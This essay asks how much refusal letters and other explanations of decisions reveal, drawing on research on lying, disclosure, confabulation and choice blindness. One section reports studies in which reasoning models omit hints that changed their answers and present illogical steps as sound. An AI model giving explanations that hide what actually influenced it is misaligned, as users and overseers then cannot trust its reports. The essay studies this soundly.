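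Kartik finds that almost every sender still exaggerates, but the receiver is not systematically deceived. Suppose applicants expect banks to overstate shortfalls by 0.2. If a bank with a shortfall of 0.3 reported it honestly, its applicant would believe it was 0.1. So the bank falsely writes 0.5, and she correctly concludes that the shortfall is 0.3. Near the top of the scale, banks run out of room to exaggerate and send the same messages for different shortfalls, so she can't tell those shortfalls apart. The higher the cost of lying, the less banks exaggerate and the more she learns. If the cost is very high, they come close to telling the truth.

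Kartik's example of inflated language is the stock analyst whose firm also helps the company he covers sell its shares. Such analysts tend to recommend the stock too favorably, although their pay and reputation depend partly on being accurate. Their reputation gives them a reason not to lie because investors can later check the recommendation against the share price. A loan applicant who gets a false reason from a bank may never find out, in which case the lie doesn't hurt the bank's reputation.

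People often tell the truth even when no one can find out whether they lied. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines 90 experiments with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, each participant rolls a die or tosses a coin in private and reports the result, with higher reports earning more money. The experimenter cannot tell whether any one person lied, but knows how often each result should come up in a large group.

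Abeler and colleagues scaled reports so that 0 is the average for a completely honest group and 1 means that everyone claims the highest payment. The average report was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The size of the possible gain, which ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, made hardly any difference. Some participants also seem to have lied only a little, since people who rolled a six-sided die reported the second-highest result more than one time in six.

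For a coin toss that pays only for heads, an average of 0.234 would mean that about 62 people in 100 reported heads. If nobody who tossed heads reported tails, 50 of them were honest and 12 were lying. A report of heads would then be true 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without the report. The report would have a likelihood ratio of about 4, even though the speaker was paid for saying heads and nobody could check.

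Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants to find out why people are so honest. In one, participants drew from an urn. When the share of high-paying draws rose from 10 to 60 per cent, the share who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. Claiming a high-paying draw was less suspicious when such draws were common. Participants also lied less when the experimenter could see what they had drawn. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

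The urn result is bad news for the loan applicant because it suggests that liars tend to choose ordinary-sounding claims, such as "your income is too low". It is also unclear how far the experiments apply to banks. Some participants were bankers, but they were reporting their own draws for their own money. A loan officer who picks a reason from a form may feel less responsible for it, and guilt can't deter a program that fills in the form.

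### Checks that somebody else might make

A penalty can discourage lying where conscience does not. Suppose a bank gains 1,000 by giving a false reason, for example because it avoids a complaint, and has to pay 50,000 if an inspector finds out. If the chance of this is p, lying costs the bank 50,000 × p on average. This exceeds the gain if p is above 1,000/50,000, or 2 per cent. In general, a penalty deters a lie if the chance of getting caught times the penalty is greater than the gain. (If the bank also has to give back the 1,000, slightly less than 2 per cent is enough.)

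The chance of getting caught is what matters, and it is lower than the chance of an inspection if inspectors miss some lies. If they recognise only half of the false reasons they look at, they need to inspect more than 4 per cent of the bank's letters. Penalising honest letters by mistake also weakens the deterrent. If 1 per cent of honest letters lead to the same penalty, honesty costs the bank 500 on average, and the chance of getting caught for a lie has to be above 3 per cent.

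Inspections can therefore make a letter informative to an applicant even if nobody inspects hers. Suppose the penalty deters half of the lies in the earlier example, where 57 letters that blamed income were true and 38 were false. The chance that such a letter is true then rises from 60 to 75 per cent.

To rely on the penalty to deter lying, she needs to know roughly how much banks gain by lying, which may vary between banks. A 2 per cent chance of a 50,000 penalty will not stop a bank that saves 200,000 by hiding illegal discrimination. So the banks that continue to lie may be the ones whose real reasons are worst. The penalty also has to affect the person who chooses the false reason. Citibank agreed to pay for refusing applicants with Armenian surnames, but its employees had written the refusal letters. Such a payment deters an employee only if he expects the bank to discipline him or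 cares about its losses.

### Proof that the decider keeps to itself

So far the bank has been free to write anything. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied senders who can prove what they know or withhold it, but cannot lie about it. For example, an inspector might compare a bank's stated reasons with its files and give it a grade. The bank can then publish the grade, which anyone can confirm, or not mention it.

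Suppose every bank has a grade from 1 to 5, the grades are equally common, and every bank wants applicants to think its grade is high. If no bank published its grade, applicants would assume that each had the average grade of 3, so banks with a 4 or a 5 would do better by publishing. Applicants would then realise that the silent banks had a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so the banks with a 3 would publish as well. That would leave the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so the 2s would also publish. Only banks with a 1 have nothing to gain from publishing, so applicants should assume that any bank that stays silent has a 1.

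A bank may be silent because it has no proof to show. If the inspector has graded only half of the banks, those with a 3 or more should still publish, but those with a 1 or 2 can hide among the ungraded ones. An applicant should then expect a silent bank to deserve about 2.6 on average. Publishing may also be expensive or reveal other customers' data. The applicant therefore has some reason to suspect a bank that sends only a sentence when it could have attached the scoring sheet. How much depends on whether the bank had a good excuse.

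People seem to be less suspicious of silence than they should be. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One participant saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to another participant or say nothing. The second participant then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a more accurate guess, while the first participant earned more for a higher one. Participants who saw high numbers usually showed them, and those who saw low numbers often kept quiet. Hiding low numbers was the right choice for them, because the guessers did not lower their guesses enough in response to silence. The guessers became sceptical enough only after repeatedly learning what the hidden numbers had been.

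### Stories fitted to facts that both sides know

A bank can also mislead an applicant by interpreting facts she already knows, without saying anything about facts hidden from her. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a speaker who proposes an account of how known facts came about. They assume the listener adopts whichever account makes the facts most probable and draws her conclusions from it.

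Suppose an applicant knows how a bank branch decided its last ten applications from her neighbourhood. It refused the first five, approved two, refused one and approved two more. If the branch always approves 40 per cent of such applications, the probability of this exact sequence is about 0.0012. The bank tells her that a new manager arrived after the fifth decision, that his predecessor refused everybody from the area, and that he approves 80 per cent. If this is true, the probability of the sequence is 0.082, about 70 times higher. If she judges this explanation only by how well it fits the decisions, she will expect an 80 per cent chance of approval.

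But the bank could choose the date and both approval rates after looking at the record, so it could have found a story that fitted at least as well as a constant rate, whatever the branch had done. A fairer comparison would take into account all the dates and rates it might have named. If she considers them all equally likely beforehand, the record favours a change at some date over a constant rate by only about 3 to 1. She might also ask when the new manager arrived, which somebody could check.

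A good fit also limits what a speaker can achieve. Suppose the applicant suspects that the loan officer was prejudiced, and the bank replies that any officer would have refused somebody with her figures. This explanation fits perfectly, because it makes the refusal certain. But if any officer would have refused her, she learns nothing about this one from the refusal. The explanation can remove the suspicion that the refusal caused, but it cannot make her think better of the officer than she did before. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that speakers generally face this trade-off, since accounts that fit better change the listener's beliefs less.

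An honest rival who tells the listener the true account doesn't always protect her from a false one. Chance events often make the true account fit the facts badly, so a false one can easily fit better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competing speakers tend to push each other towards accounts that fit ever more closely. Each of these accounts makes the facts look inevitable, so the listener may dismiss facts that should have changed her mind.

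Barron and Fries (2023), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested these ideas in experiments where advisers explained a company's record of good and bad years to investors. Some advisers earned more if the investor became too optimistic or too pessimistic about the company. Their stories shifted the investors' beliefs, and stories that fitted the record more closely were more persuasive. The advisers seem to have expected this, since they adapted their stories to the record while steering the investors towards the conclusion that paid them. A close fit was therefore poor evidence that an adviser was telling the truth, because dishonest advisers aimed for it too.

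## Sincere explanations from deciders who do not know their reasons

The advisers in that experiment knew which story would earn them more. A loan officer who confabulates believes the reason in his refusal letter, so neither guilt nor a penalty will make him correct it. A sincere letter tells the applicant something about the decision if the officer remembered what moved him. But he may instead have asked himself why loan officers usually refuse people like her and written down the answer, which she could have guessed without him.

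An experimenter can test which of these is happening. She finds out what influenced a decision, then asks both the decider and an outsider who has only a rough description of the case what influenced it. If the decider's account is no closer to the truth than the outsider's, we learn no more from it than from a made-up story. Psychologists began running this test on people in the 1970s, and computer scientists now run versions of it on language models, the programs behind chatbots.

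### Guessing at one's own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected cases in which people misreport what influenced them. In one of their own studies, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

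In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs were meant to bring particular answers to mind, in this case "Tide", and on average they doubled the frequency of such answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Those statements may well have been true, but they would have been just as true of students who had not memorised the pairs, and those students gave the expected answers half as often.

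Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by applying a theory about what usually causes such choices, rather than by remembering how they made it. Somebody who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties. On this account, he uses his own memory of the party only to check quickly that his worst enemies weren't there.

Nisbett and Wilson named several limits of the studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. The memorised words may have been only one of several causes, so a student who credited the Tide box could have been right that it mattered more than the words. Some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position because it sounded silly.

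Nisbett and Wilson also report an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that included the outsiders. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. Four details appeared in some files but not others: that the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each of these five factors had influenced each rating. The experimenters measured each factor's actual influence by comparing the average ratings of readers who had and had not been given that information.

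Without seeing any file, the outsiders answered general questions, such as how much they would like somebody if they knew she was attractive. In the table, a correlation of 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and real influence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
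| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders were at least as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Everyone knows that an academic record is supposed to count towards intelligence. The readers and the outsiders both did badly on the other three ratings, in much the same way.

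Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report does not prove that people are aware of their reasons. To show awareness, the report must be more accurate than one from an outsider who has only a general description of the situation. By this standard, the letter an applicant receives can be true without telling her anything. An officer who cannot tell what moved him and always cites income, because it is the obvious reason, may often be right. But his letter tells her no more than one from a liar who writes "income" as often as an honest officer does.

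### Objections to the comparison

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that the theory was impossible to refute as stated, and that several of the experiments used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own reasons. They suggested that psychologists ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it.

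One weakness of the table is that each correlation compares only five averages, one for each thing the experimenters varied. With so few points, a correlation normally has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The correlations of 0.94 and 0.99 exceed that, but those near zero are far too imprecise to show that the readers knew nothing about why they liked the applicant.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises a different objection, that agreement between participants and outsiders is a confounded test of introspection. A driver may know that she braked because the light was red, while her passenger only guesses it, yet both give the same answer. This is a serious problem for anyone studying how introspection works, but it matters less to someone who receives an explanation. If strangers can always supply the same reason as the driver, her passengers gain nothing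 by asking her, however she knows it.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) write in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that this line of research stalled in the 1980s, partly because nobody could say what a genuine report of one's reasons would look like. They wanted cases in which the experimenter could be sure that a particular person's stated reason was wrong.

### Reasons for choices that nobody made

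Johansson, Hall and colleagues had found a way to produce such cases in 2005. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times for each person, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead, so participants had to explain a choice they hadn't made.

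Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13 per cent. Johansson and colleagues later told them about the trick and let them pick out any photographs they thought had been switched. Counting these later detections, including lucky guesses, participants caught no more than 26 per cent of the switches. The similarity of the two faces made no difference to detection. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed such a trick.

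Most people who missed a switch readily gave reasons for their choice. Some of these reasons were certainly wrong, because they named features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked the blonde. A few reasons fitted only the original face. For example, one participant cited a woman's smile while holding the picture of a solemn woman. Many other reasons, such as "a nice face", fitted both faces.

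Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between the reasons for real choices and those for switched ones. The two groups of explanations were also about equally long and contained about as much laughter. The only difference was that people questioned their own motives somewhat more often after a switch, though still in only 5 per cent of cases.

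In their follow-up study, Johansson and colleagues looked for subtler signs. They recorded explanations from 80 new participants, encouraging half of them to talk for up to a minute, and counted features such as hedges, pauses and pronouns in the 391 usable recordings. Two of about fifty comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. In the longer explanations, nouns made up 8.9 per cent of the words after a real choice and 7.8 per cent after a switched one, and positive adjectives were slightly more common after a real choice. Neither difference appeared in the recordings from 2005. Fifty comparisons would produce two or three such results by chance, so an applicant should not expect to recognise a confabulated letter by its wording.

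If people can explain a decision they never made as convincingly as one they did make, an explanation is weaker evidence of someone's reasons when we have no other way to check it. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical conclusion, that people may invent their reasons for real choices too, and that truthful reports are what needs special proof. The experiment doesn't establish this, because people can invent some explanations without inventing all of them, even if nobody can tell which are which.

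Experimenters have also found the effect with other materials. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched them, and asked the shoppers to explain their choice during a second tasting. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, say the effect has been replicated in a variety of domains.

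But how often people miss the switches varies a good deal. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about one switch in ten at the time, but more than half when the experimenters asked afterwards. Children choosing between toys noticed at least half of the switches immediately.

People who miss a switch may still remember what they chose. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate on a ten-point scale how sympathetic 20 faces looked. The researchers secretly changed three of the ratings by three points, then asked participants to explain some of their ratings, including the changed ones. Participants accepted the changed rating nearly 41 per cent of the time. But when they later heard that some ratings were false and tried to recall the originals,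 they gave the false rating in only 3 per cent of cases.

Some participants may have noticed the switch and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (late 2025) argues from pupil measurements and behaviour that many people detect the switch, whether or not they report it. It also suggests that people with only a vague idea of their original choice may accept the new one and find reasons for it. If that is right, part of what looked like confabulation was politeness or indifference. An explanation given out of politeness is no more reliable than a confabulated one, but the speaker could probably give a better one if the choice mattered to him. Choosing between two strangers' faces in a few seconds matters little to anyone, and a loan officer has at least a file and some training to go by.

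### What people can report about themselves

Newer work on more deliberate choices has found greater self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* asked people to choose between options that differed on several attributes, and estimated from each person's choices how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The average correlation between the estimated and reported weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of the participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. A group of decision scientists had predicted that people would know substantially less about their own weights.

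How much a recipient would learn from such a report depends on how much people differ in what they care about. If almost everybody cares most about price, a stranger can say so as well as the person who chose. Nisbett and Wilson made this point about stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, whose accounts of how they weigh evidence match their judgments at least to some extent. Both groups learn in training how they are supposed to weigh evidence, so Nisbett and Wilson asked whether a broker's account of his own weights would predict his judgments any better than his account of his neighbour's.

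A loan officer at a bank with a written minimum income for borrowers is in a similar position. If he follows the rule, his explanation of a decision is likely to be right, but he got it from the manual. An applicant who hasn't read the manual still learns something from him, though any of his colleagues could have told her the same thing. If the bank lets him use his own judgment, his account of how he weighed her income against her savings is more doubtful, but she couldn't easily get it from a colleague or a manual.

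The officer does know some things that no outsider could guess. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they were paying attention to, what they were trying to do, and how they have reacted to similar things in the past. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, whose 1980 reply centred on attention, argued that people can report what is on their minds while they work on a problem, but have to fill in the gaps when asked later about causes they never paid attention to. The officer can therefore say with some authority that he stopped reading before he got to the page with her income, or that he was trying to clear his desk by five, but with much less authority that her accent made no difference. Delay makes his explanation less reliable, because he may forget what was in the file and fall back on what such files usually contain.

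Applicants tend to care most about influences like the accent. An officer who sincerely denies being prejudiced is claiming that something implausible or embarrassing had no effect on him, and claims of that kind were the least accurate in these experiments.

### Planting a reason in a language model

A language model can also produce an explanation for its answer, and researchers can test that explanation more directly than they can test a person's. They ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular option, then pick out the cases in which the model switches to that option when the hint is added. In those cases they know the hint made a difference, so they can check whether the explanation mentions it.

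In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave hints to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The hints included a remark that a professor favoured one option, and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning led to the hinted answer as if there had been no hint.

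*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied the method to 12 models whose developers have released them for anyone to run, and looked separately at the intermediate reasoning and the final answer. A misleading hint had influenced 10,506 answers. In 55.4 per cent of these cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the final answer did not. In 11.8 per cent neither did, and in 0.5 per cent only the answer did, which leaves about 32 per cent in which both did. Readers of the reasoning would thus have found the hint in almost nine cases out of ten, and readers of the answer in only a third. The rates differed widely between models and kinds of hint. (They are also far above those of Chen and colleagues for the reasoning itself, but the two studies used different models and questions.)

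For a reader who sees only the answer, its failure to mention a hint is weak evidence that the hint had no influence. Suppose a hint influences half of a model's answers, a third of those mention it, and uninfluenced answers never do. A mention would then prove that the hint influenced the answer, but the lack of one only lowers the chance from 50 to 40 per cent.

It is difficult to say whether such an omission is more like a lie or a confabulation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined cases in which models reached an answer through a blatantly illogical step that they presented as sound. Each model then judged, in a separate conversation, whether its own reasoning contained such a step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged all 13 questions where humans had confirmed one, DeepSeek R1 flagged both of its 2, and Qwen 72B, a weaker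 model, flagged 3 of its 10. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the 56 other questions, so it may just flag errors too readily. And a model that can recognise a mistake when asked about it may not have registered the mistake while making it.

### Predicting a model from its own account

With both the planted hints and the row of stockings, researchers chose influences that a good explanation should mention but a plausible one would leave out. This is a reasonable way to find omissions, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how much people learn from a model's explanations of its ordinary decisions.

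*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested models' explanations for self-consistency. For example, if a model says that a certain change would have altered its answer, the researcher makes that change and asks again. The results depended heavily on the model and the task, and the paper concludes that people cannot generally trust such explanations. It adds that there is no reason to trust more open-ended explanations, which cannot be tested this way.

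*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests the freer kind too. Other models try to predict how a model will decide a case, first without and then with that model's explanation of a similar case. Every model's explanations helped, raising the share of correct predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and correcting between 11 and 36.5 per cent of the mistakes. For example, if somebody could predict 70 of a bank program's 100 decisions and explanations corrected a third of their mistakes, they would get 80 right. Weak models' explanations helped less, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations were not consistently better, and more reasoning improved them little.

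These figures show that a model's account of itself carries some information. But they compare having the account with having none, and an outsider's guess can also improve predictions. If a model refuses an applicant with large debts, any competent reader might suggest the debts as the reason, and that suggestion would help predict the next decision. To meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the model's own account has to help more than one written by another model that has seen the same application and result.

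Felix Binder and colleagues ran a similar contest in 2024, in *Looking Inward*, using predictions instead of explanations. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it drew on something the records didn't contain. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks. In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues compared models' stated judgments about grammar with the probabilities that the same models assign to sentences, and found no such advantage. A model's judgments predicted its own probabilities no better than a closely similar model's judgments would be expected to. Whether a program has privileged access to itself may therefore depend on the question, as it seems to with people.

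*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether models' explanations reflect real introspection and whether the tests for this are reliable. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions and explain the same answer differently, so a single mismatch proves little. Asking for an explanation can also make its answers worse. These are good reasons to repeat each test many times, which is possible with a program but harder with a loan officer, who would become suspicious after receiving the same application ten times.

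### Whether machines face a double standard

If people know so little about their own reasons, it may seem unfair to demand more from a program. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of automated decisions overestimate how transparent human decisions are and therefore hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. When a judge or a loan officer tells us which considerations counted, we accept that without asking for a brain scan. Zerilli and colleagues would accept the same sort of explanation from a program.

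Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes justified, because there are situations in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. (This Günther is not the one who studied when explanations are informative.)

The experiments support Zerilli and colleagues' low opinion of human transparency, but one can draw the opposite lesson from them, that perhaps we have been asking too little of officers if their sincere accounts may be no better than a stranger's guess. A bank could compare an officer's explanations with his decisions over several hundred files, roughly as one would test a program.

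There are also reasons to require more of the program than of the officer. A stranger's guess about a person's reasons is often right, because people in the same culture are influenced by many of the same things. This makes an officer's confabulated explanation more likely to be correct. A program may rely on a pattern in the data that no human would think of, so the most plausible explanation could be wrong nearly every time. The program may also decide every application the bank receives, so one unreported influence affects all of them, whereas a prejudiced officer affects only the ones he handles. Finally, testing the program is comparatively easy, so requiring a test seems reasonable even if the same test would be impractical on a human.

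Under Zerilli and colleagues' standard, the applicant would get considerations she can examine and dispute, whether from an officer or a program, but she would not learn whether her surname had influenced the decision. How useful that is depends on what she wants from the explanation.

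## Reasons that can be judged apart from their history

Some statements are useful even if they reveal nothing about the real reason behind them, so the sceptic can't conclude from that lack alone that the letter is worthless. If a mathematician receives a proof from a rival who only wants to show off, she can check it line by line. If every line follows from the ones before, the theorem is true, regardless of how the rival found the proof or why he sent it. Likewise, a lawyer who quotes a statute on behalf of a client he despises still shows the judge where to look, and she can read the passage herself.

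A letter refusing a loan can contain reasons that the applicant can judge without knowing how the officer reached the decision. If the letter says that the repayments would take half of her pay, she can check this, and it counts against the loan even if it wasn't why the officer refused.

### What moved the decider and what supports the decision

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move a person to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Explanations report motivating reasons, and justifications offer normative ones. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who suspects he has caught a disease that spreads through blood. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor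 without putting anyone else at risk.

Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by automated decisions need a justification but not an explanation. Understanding a program doesn't make its decisions acceptable. They imagine a simple program that ranks patients for organ transplants by sensible criteria, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. People who understood this program would trust it less. People can also rely on something without understanding it. They have used paracetamol to relieve pain for decades, although scientists still don't fully know how it works.

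The main analogy is with appeal courts. An American appeal court usually accepts the facts that the trial judge found, and asks whether she made legal errors and whether her stated reasons are sound. It reviews those reasons even if it suspects that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor. Similarly, when a judge decides whether "navigable waters" in a statute include wetlands, her desire to protect wetlands doesn't make the arguments for either reading stronger or weaker.

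This seems right about statutes, which anyone can read, but less convincing about facts. An appeal court that accepts a trial judge's finding that a witness lied relies on the judge's word, because it never saw the witness. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter, which is hard to explain if only the quality of the stated reasons counts. One answer is that some of those reasons depend on the judge's word, which a bribe gives us grounds to doubt. The loan applicant knows her own income, but she has to rely on the bank's word that people on her income often fail to repay.

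### Reasons from people whose minds nobody can read

Defenders of machine-learning programs often reply to critics, as Zerilli and colleagues did, that human minds are opaque too. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, thinks this reply misses the point of asking for reasons. Institutions require people to give reasons because people are opaque and prone to bias and error. The institutions don't expect those reasons to be an accurate report of anyone's thoughts.

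If Strandburg is right, the experiments on confabulation are less damaging to reason-giving than they appear. A judge who doesn't know what moved her can still write an opinion that other people can test. Schauer (2009) notes in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that sceptics about legal reasoning believe policy preferences and other influences from outside the law explain more of judges' decisions than the judges realise. These sceptics don't generally accuse judges of lying. One could accept their view and still want judges to publish their reasons.

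A large institution may not have a single mind for an explanation to describe. Strandburg distinguishes the people who set an institution's goals, those who turn the goals into rules, and those who apply the rules to cases. In a bank, the directors might want fewer bad debts, a risk department might set a minimum income for borrowers, and a loan officer might apply it. They need to give one another reasons so they can coordinate their work and notice mistakes.

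A judge can apply a fixed limit on drivers' blood alcohol without knowing the basis for it but, as Strandburg points out, can't sensibly depart from a sentencing guideline without knowing why it recommends that sentence. Similarly, if a loan officer knows that the minimum income is there to ensure that borrowers can afford the repayments, he can see why a retired applicant with large savings might deserve an exception.

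Babic and colleagues mention other benefits of having to justify decisions. People may decide better if they have to stop and think, and a patient who is refused care may at least feel that the hospital has acknowledged her. Even a false justification gives critics something to challenge. But they also warn that a justification can serve to placate people. A letter justifying a refusal leaves an applicant worse off if it persuades her not to complain when she could have had the decision overturned.

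### Checking the answer instead of the adviser

Fok and Weld (2023) draw a similar distinction in *In Search of Verifiability*, a paper on how people use advice from AI programs. They contrast an explanation's faithfulness with its verifiability, meaning how well it lets the user check that the advice is correct, and argue that verifiability matters more for a single decision.

One of their examples is a program that reports whether a maze has a solution. If it only outputs "yes", the user has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also highlights a path, she can quickly trace it with her finger. The path helps her just as much even if the program guessed the answer first and looked for a path afterwards, which would make the path unfaithful as an explanation. If the path runs into a wall, she knows that path is wrong, though another might exist.

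A faithful explanation can be much less useful. Suppose a program classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, which praise the special effects. The highlights may show exactly how it reached its answer. But the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, and the user won't know that unless she reads the rest.

Even a very bad adviser can help if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine somebody who sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and gets 80 per cent right on her own. She has help from a program that gets only 10 per cent right. If she can always tell when the program is right, she can accept those answers and rely on her own judgment for the rest. She will then get 80 per cent of the remaining 90 per cent right herself, which brings the total to 82 per cent.

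Fok and Weld also reviewed experiments covering 29 combinations of study and task to see where a person and a program working as a team did better than either did alone. The explanations let users check the program's answer in only five, and the team did better in all five. The team did better in just three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when users saw only the program's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the results. The five successes also came from mazes and quiz-like questions, which have definite answers.

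In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference. But the analysis didn't compare explanations that users could check with ones they couldn't, so it doesn't settle whether Fok and Weld are right.

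No one can check in advance whether a lending decision is right. Fok and Weld point out that two people may submit identical loan applications, and one may repay while the other defaults. The applicant can check the bank's arithmetic about her repayments, but neither she nor the bank can check whether she would have repaid. A letter can therefore give her a reason she can verify, even though she can't verify that the decision was right.

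### What a stated reason commits the decider to

A reason can also be useful for what it implies about other cases. Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. Someone who gives a reason is therefore committed, though not absolutely, to deciding the same way when the reason applies again.

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns 28,000 because of her surname, but writes that it doesn't make loans of this size to anyone with an income below 30,000. If somebody holds the bank to that reason, the next applicant who earns 29,000 can tell that he would be refused too. The reason didn't explain the first refusal, but it has become an accurate description of what the bank will do from now on. People who earn more than 30,000 learn less, because the bank hasn't promised to lend to all of them.

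The commitment also makes lying expensive. If the bank would otherwise lend to 1,000 people a year with incomes below 30,000, at a profit of 200 each, sticking to the invented minimum costs it 200,000 a year. A dishonest bank would therefore prefer a reason that applies to few of its good customers, or one too vague to apply to anybody else. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", from the regulator's sample form, is convenient because it lets the bank avoid stating what income would have been sufficient.

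All this depends on someone holding the bank to its reasons. Courts do this through precedent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a precedent has practical authority over later judges, beyond being evidence of the right decision. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* describes the resulting obligation to follow earlier decisions even when one thinks they were mistaken. A bank normally has no such obligation to follow the letters it sent last year. It can refuse one applicant for earning 28,000 and lend to another on the same income the next day, and neither is likely to hear about the other.

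Commitments can also do harm if the reason was bad. Sherwin, discussing Schauer's work in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, notes that judges who explain their decisions make rules for future cases, and that the particular dispute in front of them can bias their judgment. A loan officer thinking about one young applicant may likewise write down a minimum income that makes no sense for pensioners with savings. Stevens (2020), in *Setting precedents without making norms?*, agrees that judges should state their reasons, but argues that they may sometimes do better not to turn those reasons into a precise general rule. But people then learn less about how the court will decide their own cases.

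### Finding a respectable reason for almost anything

Being able to check a reason protects people very little if a respectable reason is available for nearly every decision. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) measured how often such a reason is available. They used records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom a program called COMPAS had assessed for risk of reoffending. They set aside 1,235 of these people as test cases and used the other records to check justifications.

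Zhou and Joachims compared four ways of classifying defendants as high or low risk. The first used COMPAS's actual predictions. The second was deliberately racist, ranking defendants by race. The third was always right because it used the records of who had reoffended within two years. The fourth was random.

A justification could include up to three facts about the defendant's criminal record or current charge, but not race, sex or age. For example, one might be that people with a certain charge and a certain number of earlier convictions reoffended more often than defendants in general. A justification counted as verified if the past records showed a statistically significant difference in the claimed direction.

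| Classification | Defendants with a justification that checks out | Similar defendants who got the same decision | The same, if justifications may mention race |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 92% | 67% | 69% |
| Racist | 88% | 62% | 92% |
| Always right | 92% | 67% | 68% |
| Random | 83% | 50% | 50% |

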